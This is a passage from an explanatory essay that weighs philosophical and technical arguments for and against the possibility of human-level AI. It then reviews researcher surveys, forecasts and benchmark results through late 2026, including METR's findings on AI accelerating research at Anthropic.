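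The weak step is "I know that I am sound". People contradict themselves, and mathematicians have published proofs that turned out to be wrong. If I don't know that I am sound, I can say only that *if* F′ is sound then its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove that conditional too. A formal system that captured everything a person can work out would also presumably be enormous, and the person might be unable to tell which system it was, let alone write out its Gödel sentence.

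Turing had already answered a simpler form of the argument. He agreed that every particular machine has limits, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. A person who exposes one machine's limits has beaten only that machine, and another machine might be cleverer than both. According to Raatikainen, a philosopher who has written on the argument, numerous logicians and philosophers, beginning with Gödel and Turing, have found that such direct arguments from the theorem fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists consistency first among possible objections to Lucas.

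Even if the argument worked, it would show that for every machine there is at least one mathematical sentence that some person could recognise as true and the machine could not. Such a machine might still do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person, because hardly any of that work involves recognising Gödel sentences. Penrose went further and concluded that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can reproduce. If so, the machine's handicap might extend to much more ordinary thinking. But his conclusion is a further hypothesis about the brain that doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

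### Bodies and souls

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, argued that experienced drivers and nurses do not work through rules and could not state the rules if asked. They rely on know-how acquired by having a body and living among other people, which also gives them a sense of what matters in a situation. Dreyfus concluded that computers, which have rules but no body or life among people, will never have the know-how that human intelligence requires.

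Turing had considered a similar argument. He agreed that no list of rules could tell people what to do in every situation. A driver may have a rule for a red light and another for a green one, but none for when a fault turns on both. However, he distinguished "rules of conduct", which people consult, from "laws of behaviour", which describe what their bodies do whether they know it or not. People can lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour. The laws of a computer's circuits likewise determine what it does, even if no line in its program mentions broken traffic lights. Dreyfus was largely right about the AI programs of his time, whose designers tried to write out common sense as explicit rules. His criticism is much weaker against systems that learn from examples, since these acquire something like know-how that nobody has stated.

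As evidence against the need for a body, Turing cited Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child and still received an education. He took her case to show that teaching is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. But Keller had hands and learned language by touch, so her case shows only that a mind can develop without sight and hearing, not without a body. A more direct reply to Dreyfus is that engineers can give a computer cameras and arms. If he was right, human-level AI will need a robot body, or perhaps a long robot childhood, but he has not shown that no machine could have one. He may also have been wrong about the need for a body, because the way people learn what a cup is need not be the only way.

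Other people deny that the mind is physical. In the religious form of the argument, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to humans but not to machines, so no machine can think. Turing accepted none of this, but he tried to answer it in religious terms. He said the argument puts a strange limit on an almighty God, who could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, and by the same reasoning to a machine. A believer can agree that God could give a machine a soul and still hold that He will not.

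Whether a soul, or any other non-physical mind, would set people apart from machines in what they can do depends on what it is supposed to do. If it affects behaviour, so that a person says and writes things that the brain alone would not have produced, then somewhere in the brain matter must move in ways that physical causes do not explain. Neuroscientists have not found such a place, although they are very far from having traced every cause of what a person says. If the soul only accounts for experience and makes no difference to behaviour, a machine without one could still do everything that people do.

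Turing thought telepathy could be a reason to believe in a non-physical mind. He considered the statistical evidence for it "overwhelming", and he thought that if it was real, one of the first ideas we would have to give up was that our bodies move by something like the known laws of physics. He called this objection to machine intelligence "quite a strong one". Few scientists today would agree with him about the evidence.

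### Recombining text

The newest popular argument concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called these systems "stochastic parrots". They argued that meaning lies in the connection between words and something outside the text, including what a speaker is trying to communicate. In their view, a language model has no access to meaning because it is trained only on the forms of words, and it stitches together sequences of words according to how they usually combine.

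Many people also conclude from this that a language model can't do anything that isn't already in its training data. The conclusion about meaning resembles Searle's and has the same limitation, since a system could lack meaning in this sense and still get the answers right. The conclusion about novelty, if true, would limit what the system can do.

How much recombination limits a language model depends on what the model recombines. If it only reshuffled sentences, it would be stuck with what people have already written. The textbook Deep Learning with Python gives a more careful account, in which language models memorise many small functions during training, then retrieve them and reapply them to the task. It says such models break down on inputs too unlike their training data, and describes an image classifier that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard because its training data contained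 no sofas. But reapplying small functions can produce new things. Every computer program recombines a small set of basic instructions, and every proof recombines a few rules of inference. The objection that a model only recombines is therefore weak until someone specifies how far the combinations reach, which only experiments can settle.

The argument applies only to machines that learn by predicting text, not to other kinds. It is an objection to present methods, although people often offer it as a reason why AI will *never* think.

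### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have a mathematical proof. Unlike Lucas or the believer in souls, they accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so they do not hold that a thinking machine is impossible in principle. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They claim that building a human-like system by learning from human data is *intractable*, which means that the time and data it takes grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no one could ever do it at a realistic scale.

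They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample is a pair made up of a situation *s* and something that a human might do in it. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a roughly human way. For each situation, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours, out of a set B of all possible behaviours. Her program passes if

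Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the score for guessing at random, which is half a per cent if 5 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like. The term ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing, where *n* measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, provided it stays above 1/nᵈ for some fixed *d*. Ingenia need only succeed with a probability that meets the same low standard. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist.

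The proof works by showing that a quick solution to her problem would also solve another problem that is known to be hard:

1. In "Perfect-vs-Chance", one receives samples of inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.
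2. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the Perfect-vs-Chance samples, treating the inputs as situations and the 0s and 1s as behaviours.
3. Test the program that comes out on new samples, and repeat the whole process enough times to rule out bad luck. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect one must exist. Otherwise none does.
4. That would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible. So Ingenia has no fast learning method.

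Like most results of this type, the proof by van Rooij and colleagues relies on the standard but unproved assumption that NP-hard problems, a large family of hard problems, have no fast solution. They conclude that whatever companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual use but goes wrong in an exponentially large number of situations. They regard the difficulties faced by Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, as a minimum, because real engineers have worse data and no guarantee of success.

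Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the mistake in the proof's second step. D starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but by the time the learning method receives the Perfect-vs-Chance samples, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour very well and fail on these other data, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method can learn *everything*, but computer scientists have known versions of this since the 1980s.

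Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be flawed by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" leaves the mathematics unchanged, so learning to label the photographs should be intractable. But programs have done it well since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey.

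Human behaviour, like photographs, has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write sentences that are close to grammatical. Every learning method favours some patterns over others, which is called its inductive bias, and a method whose bias suits the data can succeed where a blind search would be hopeless. The ImageNet programs succeeded at first because their design suited images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that no bias suits human behaviour, not that anyone has found one or ever will. Children are some evidence that one exists, since they learn to behave like people in a few years. But they start with a brain that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, so their success is little evidence of how soon engineers could find an equivalent.

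One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes functions as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the written working, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data omit it, the problem becomes artificial, like predicting someone's coded messages without seeing the secret key, which no person could do either.

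Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It also undermines the claim that Ingenia's difficulties are a minimum. Her perfect data made her task easier in some respects, but replacing human behaviour with arbitrary data made it harder in another. Even a repaired proof would cover only the imitation of people from samples of their behaviour. A machine could do a chemist's work, or cause a catastrophe, without doing anything the way a human would.

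### Intelligence as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, take a different route to a stronger conclusion. They are strict materialists, so they have no use for souls, and they still hold that human-level AI is impossible:

1. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody can construct an adequate mathematical model of that system.
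2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living organism in a changing environment, and nobody will ever be able to model such a system adequately.
3. So no computer will reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith support the second step mainly by arguing that complex systems are "non-ergodic". In an ergodic process, the average over one long enough history equals the average over many histories side by side. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average wealth of a huge crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a typical gambler wins about as often as he loses, and a win and a loss together multiply his wealth by 0.9, so he loses about 5% a round and nearly everyone in the crowd goes broke. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning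 assumes the future will resemble the data a system has learned from, and that human life keeps producing situations where this is false, so good results on past data don't guarantee good results later.

That is true, but the lack of a guarantee does not prove that a machine will fail. People also learn from the past and face new situations with no guarantee of coping, so if this ruled out intelligence, it would rule out human intelligence too. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people cope because they are complex systems. Their argument would then depend on the claim that engineers must model such a system before they can build something that does its work. Evolution produced brains without modelling anything, and engineers already train networks whose inner workings they can't describe. Landgrebe and Smith class language models as partial models of a complex system, and they accept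 that these are very effective for writing software as long as people review the results carefully. The mathematics of ergodicity does not show how much intellectual work partial models can take over.

### The case for possibility: copying a brain

The main argument on the other side comes from the Australian philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010). *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* quotes it in four lines, the last of which is the conclusion:

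1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long).
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long).

Emulating a brain means running a computer program that reproduces the workings of the brain's parts closely enough to behave as the brain does. In this argument, "AI" means human-level AI, "before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are events that would stop the work, such as a nuclear war.

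**The brain is a machine.** Anyone who believes in a soul that affects behaviour will reject this, and so will Lucas. Penrose could accept that the brain is physical but deny that it is the kind of machine a computer can copy. Everyone else, including Landgrebe and Smith, will probably accept it if "machine" only means a physical system that obeys natural laws.

Doubters have their strongest case against the premise that we will be able to emulate the brain. An essay in The New Atlantis lists questions that scientists would have to answer first, including which physical properties of the brain's basic working parts a simulation could safely leave out. Simulating only how nerve cells are connected and when they fire would be an enormous task of a familiar kind, but the task would be much harder if the chemistry inside each cell mattered in detail. Landgrebe and Smith consider the brain at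 the level of particles and point out that nobody could measure the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy.

An emulation may not need any of this. Programmers can imitate an old computer on a new one without tracking its electrons, because they know which of its properties matter. Nobody yet knows which properties of the brain matter. An emulation also doesn't have to do exactly what a particular brain would have done. Turing made this point about analogue machines, whose exact answers a digital computer can't predict. If asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and nobody could tell the two machines apart by their answers. Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would yield only one possible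 history and couldn't predict an open environment. But a person has only one history too and can't predict an open environment either, so a machine that did only as well as a person would still be human-level AI.

**An emulation would be AI.** According to *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, the most debated assumption is perhaps that either an emulation could have a conscious mind or intelligence doesn't need one. Searle would say that the emulation understands nothing. But if AI is defined by what it can do, the step from emulation to AI is close to trivial, because an emulation that behaves as the brain does can do the brain's work.

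Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious objection to Chalmers is that human life may end long before anyone builds machines that match the human mind. He may be right, but our extinction would not show that such machines are impossible.

The emulation argument makes it hard to maintain that human-level AI is impossible in principle while accepting that the brain is a physical system whose workings a computer could reproduce. The argument provides no support for the methods AI companies use, which do not involve copying brains, so an engineer who considers language models a dead end can still accept it. It also does not show that AI could surpass the human level.

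### Limits on what machines do and limits on what they feel

The arguments of Lovelace, van Rooij and colleagues, and Landgrebe and Smith would, if sound, limit what machines can do. Gödel's theorem would at least put certain mathematical truths beyond machines' reach. Dreyfus's argument would limit machines without a body, and the claim that language models cannot get beyond their training data would limit those models. A non-physical mind would limit machines only if it affects what people do.

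Jefferson's and Searle's arguments would limit only what we should say about a machine's inner life. The same is true of the claim that a language model has no access to meaning, and of the belief in a soul that experiences things but changes nothing. These views may well be correct. Someone who holds one of them can deny that a machine really thinks, knows or wants anything and still accept all four of the advocates' premises, as long as "aims" in the third premise means the outcomes the machine's behaviour tends to produce.

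A person who is certain that no machine will ever think may mean that machines can't be conscious or that they can't match human abilities, and may never have needed to decide which. An advocate could find out by asking whether a machine that felt nothing could still outplan a general. If the person says yes, debating consciousness would not help settle any disagreement the two have about the danger.

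## Doubts that present methods will get there

Leading AI companies train large neural networks, mostly on text, and then train them further on problems and conversations. None is trying to copy a brain, even if that could in principle produce human-level AI. Many scientists who know the companies' training methods well doubt that they lead to human-level AI, and others think they might, but only after decades. Experiments can test these doubts, unlike the dispute over whether a machine can understand Chinese. Results in 2026 weakened some of the doubts and strengthened others.

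### What AI researchers said in 2025

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About two thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to the report, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Scaling up means training bigger models on more data with more computing power.

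TechSpot and other outlets reported the 76% figure as the opinion of 475 researchers, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% therefore probably describes a smaller group who cared enough about AGI to choose that topic.

According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% of respondents believed that neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. In AAAI's results on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and rules.

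These doubts are about present methods, not about whether advanced AI is possible in principle, and people who hold them can still worry about AI. In the report's chapter on robots, Alan Mackworth writes that there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines that match or exceed human performance. Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, told New Scientist that he disapproved of the vast investment in scaling. He is also one of the best-known scientists to warn that people could lose control of AI.

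The question was also about a method that companies have since changed. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The technique is old, but companies now use far more of it. Someone who said in 2025 that scaling would not be enough could therefore have been right without AGI being any further away. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents, predicts diminishing returns from enlarging a single model, but recommends systems of agents as the way past them and argues that such systems could lead to AGI.

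### What the methods may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the most prominent scientist with this doubt. In February 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that "just scaling up" large language models would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

One of LeCun's arguments is that children take in far more data than language models do. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that in this time the child's eyes have sent the brain roughly fifty times as many bytes as there are in the text used to train a large language model. He wants machines to learn a "world model" from video and experience rather than text alone, so that they can predict what an action will do before they take it. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since most of what an eye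 sends is nearly identical to what it sent a moment earlier. Children who are blind from birth also grow up with ordinary human intelligence.

Another of his arguments is arithmetical. A language model produces its answer one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word). Suppose that each word has the same probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good. The probability that an answer of *n* words stays on course is then

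(1 − e)ⁿ.

If *e*, the chance of an error at each word, is one in a thousand, an answer of 100 words stays correct about 90% of the time, and one of 5,000 words less than 1% of the time. The weak point is the assumption that an error spoils the answer for good. People also make mistakes, but they notice and correct many of them. Models that write out their reasoning can often do the same, and they now complete tasks that take many thousands of words. The formula still fairly describes mistakes that go uncaught.

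The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data but fail unpredictably on others, because they don't reliably learn abstract rules. A child who understands "one more than", for example, can apply it to any number. Marcus expects bigger networks to have the same fault and recommends combining them with symbolic systems. He published his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. He had predicted that networks would remain unreliable, not that they would stop improving, but critics cite the timing against him. Developers have since connected language models to calculators, databases and programs that check proofs, which is partly what he recommended.

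In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2025) goes further and calls deep neural networks poor candidates for any AGI. He still sees a threat from the limitations of existing systems and the lack of rules for using them.

### Slow adoption and missing blueprints

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on how long it takes to put a technology to use than on what the models lack. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity. Inventing a method, turning it into a dependable product, and reorganising work around that product are separate steps, and each takes time. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust exam results. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because lawyers'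 daily work is different from answering exam questions.

This argument is strong for hospitals and law firms but weaker for the scenario that worries advocates most, in which an AI company uses its own models to develop better ones. Such a company does not have to persuade another institution to adopt a new model and can start using it the day training ends.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, has a simpler complaint, which many outsiders probably share. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he responds to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky explained at length why superintelligence would be deadly but, according to Newport, never explained how anyone would build it. Newport compares him to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, when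 the audience would first want to know why he thinks anyone is about to clone one. Newport says that believers, if pressed, answer that an AI slightly smarter than us will build a smarter one, which will build a smarter one still. He calls this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" because it leaves out how to build the first one.

A safety researcher who shares Newport's low opinion of language models replied in the comments. He wrote that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them expected it to take fifteen years instead of five, it would be sensible to talk about fences. He asked whether Newport believed that superintelligence is impossible, that it is almost certainly more than twenty years away, or that it might come within twenty years. He said the first two positions needed arguments that Newport had not given,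 and the third was a reason to discuss superintelligence now. The researcher guessed that the odds of it arriving within twenty years were about even. Another commenter thought such numbers were mostly "vibes", and pointed out that people in the 2010s had expected self-driving cars everywhere by the 2020s.

Newport is right that nobody has a blueprint for advanced AI. But nobody had a blueprint for programs that write software or explain jokes either, and training produced such programs. The lack of a blueprint is weaker evidence against advanced AI than against bringing back dinosaurs, which nobody expects to do without one. It is still a reason to doubt anyone who claims to be certain that the next model, or the one after it, will be superintelligent.

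### Judging from a bad chatbot

Most people who doubt present methods have never heard of LeCun's formula. Their doubt comes from seeing AI products fail, such as a voice assistant that played a song when asked to set a timer, or a free chatbot that invented a court case. From such failures they easily conclude that AI is stupid, and then that the frightening kind isn't coming.

The voice assistant in someone's kitchen may be much less capable than the best AI systems. Older voice assistants mostly matched speech to a list of commands, and companies often give free users a cheaper model than paying customers. The strongest models may not be on sale. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen when METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined the company in autumn 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement,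 in which AI builds better AI.)

One can also infer less from a machine's silly mistake than from a person's. An adult who can't count the letters in a word probably can't do calculus, because people learn to count first. Language models acquire skills in a different order and take in text in chunks instead of letters, so some of them miscounted letters even though they could solve university mathematics problems.

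Inferring from one system's failure that none will succeed might be reasonable if the same failure had persisted through many generations of models despite everything developers tried. Some failures have lasted that long. Models still confidently state falsehoods, and according to AAAI's chapter on the subject, most scientists were pessimistic about a solution in the near future. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a court case has learned something important about reliability, even if the chatbot does well on exams. She should not let it file a legal brief unchecked, and she can reasonably doubt that a similar system could run a law firm next year.

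### Test results up to late 2026

Recent results count against claims that models cannot handle anything new. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the aim. Humans can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best AI models scored no more than about half a per cent when the foundation released the test in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 63% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra also scored 99.9% that day using software with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory, but the 63% is the fairer comparison with other models. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

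AI scores in mathematics also rose sharply. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level problems, was about 5% when the test was released in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the test, had meanwhile corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43, but corrections alone could hardly have produced so large a rise.

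The longest record comes from METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can do. It pays skilled people to complete a set of mostly software tasks and times them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study, gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), doubling about every seven months. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

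The "week" is much less exact than the "50 minutes". METR originally based a task's length on how long it took the people who succeeded, and they had to finish within eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so the set could not properly measure a model that did nearly all of them. In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks but relied on estimates of how long people would need for them.

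A 50% success rate is also far too low for most jobs. Suppose that a system is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of words. If *h* is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−t/h).

If its failure rate were steady, a system with a horizon of 40 hours would manage 80% of tasks that take 13 hours, 99% of those that take 35 minutes, and 99.9% of those that take three and a half minutes. Real systems don't fail at a steady rate, so these figures are rough. But they show how a system could do a week's work and still be too unreliable for a five-minute job that must not go wrong.

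### Messier work

The best evidence for doubt comes from inside the AI companies. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their models complete real research tasks set by their own staff. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam corrected for vague or impossible instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from METR's benchmark are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

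Part of the gap was predictable, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster. The remaining gap of three or four times presumably exists because real tasks are vaguer than test tasks and success is harder to define. If horizons keep doubling, even a fortyfold gap would close in fewer than six doublings. Naam's finding about growth is therefore stronger evidence against short timelines than the size of the gap. Between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly than in extrapolations from METR's chart, although four months is a short time to judge a trend.

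METR's November update also found weaknesses that the original tasks could not reveal. Its staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer at once, as with a proof or a program. Nobody can check a choice of research topic that way, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

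Until recently, sceptics could add that no outsider had found AI greatly speeding up AI research. That changed on 5 November, when METR published the results of eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In August, Anthropic had said that it did not believe its models had doubled its pace.

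Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several good reasons for caution that METR itself gave: the true figure could lie between 1.3 and 3, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave very little weight to employees' estimates that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasoning. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to growth in spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

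Naam's 16 minutes and METR's doubling can both be right. A researcher who gives an assistant a hundred short jobs a day and checks the results can work much faster, even if the assistant would fail at any job lasting a week. METR found that Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant. About one year of faster progress at one company doesn't establish a lasting change, but it is no longer safe to assume that AI isn't speeding up AI research.

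### Forecasts and their record

Sceptics about timing can point to a history of failed predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AAAI's report describes several "winters" that followed when the field promised too much. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives a still older example from the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal production and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*), and that did not happen either.

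In the last few years, however, many careful forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts said 2030, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, said 2035. An AI did it in July 2025. A METR researcher published predictions for 2026 in mid-January and within weeks wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Researchers who measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning predicted a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI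 in 2027*.

The recent mistakes don't offset the older ones, because they mostly concern particular tests, whereas Simon and Musk were wrong about machines that match people in general. A forecaster could underestimate every exam score and still be right that human-level AI is decades away, if exams measure the abilities that are easier for machines to acquire.

Forecasts of human-level AI itself vary enormously:

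| Forecaster | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, 2025 | AGI, "probably" | By January 2029 |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
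| The institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the two surveys of AI researchers and warns that different wordings produce very different answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave 2047, while those asked about every *occupation* gave 2116, though the two questions are nearly equivalent. AI experts also have no track record of predicting AGI, since it hasn't happened yet. A company head who needs investors has an obvious interest in predicting an early date.

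For the 2050 figure, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a much higher bar than doing nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. In late 2025 the same panel gave only a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. One expert commented, "Every job looks easy for those not actually doing it." However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating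 progress.

Fisher and Severini think that people on both sides rely less on technical facts than on general beliefs about how technology develops. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that any one technology improves quickly and then levels off, but expects a new one to take over each time. Someone who agrees with him won't be reassured to hear that language models are a dead end, while someone who remembers Simon will ask how long the field might have to wait for the replacement.

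### Which doubts remain reasonable

LeCun, Marcus and most of AAAI's respondents may still be right that bigger language models alone will never reach human-level AI. But that is poor evidence that human-level AI is far off, because companies are free to add whatever is missing, and they employ thousands of people to look for it.

Doubt about reliability and judgement has the best evidence behind it. Nobody has shown that success on checkable problems carries over to work where the goal is vague and feedback takes years, and the figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that much of it doesn't yet. It is defensible to expect that AI will need human supervision for a long time. But unreliability offers less protection than it seems to, because some harmful tasks don't require the consistency that a job like accounting does. A hacker who gets into half of the systems he attacks is very dangerous,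 and he can try the others again.

The range of expert opinion also includes the view that human-level AI will arrive only after 2050, but it doesn't support certainty about this. Even a panel that has tended to underestimate progress puts the chance of a very demanding kind of AGI by 2050 at roughly two in five. The test results have made it much harder to defend the claims that models can only repeat what they have read, that they cannot cope with an unfamiliar problem, or that progress has stalled. Anyone who formed one of these opinions by using a voice assistant in 2023 has good reason to test it again on a current model.

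## Why doubt survives new evidence

Test results from 2026 contradict several popular claims about AI, such as the claim that models can only repeat what they have read. Many people who still make those claims may never have heard of the results, and doubt of that kind needs no psychological explanation. Bregman, a Dutch historian on the political left, suspects in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that many sceptics tried ChatGPT in 2023, saw it fail to write a decent limerick and never used it again. He also blames journalists. He writes that when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from the public, no major news site put the story on its front page.

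Other doubters know the results but have not changed their minds. Some writers think these people have psychological reasons for resisting the evidence. The doubters may instead have weighed it sensibly and found it weaker than advocates do. Nobody knows how many such doubters there are, because pollsters questioned different people each time and did not ask them what they had seen.

### Successes that stop counting

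According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), people used to treat arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as signs of intelligence, but stopped once machines outperformed people at them. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls this the "AI effect", in which people assume that a task requires intelligence only until a machine succeeds at it.

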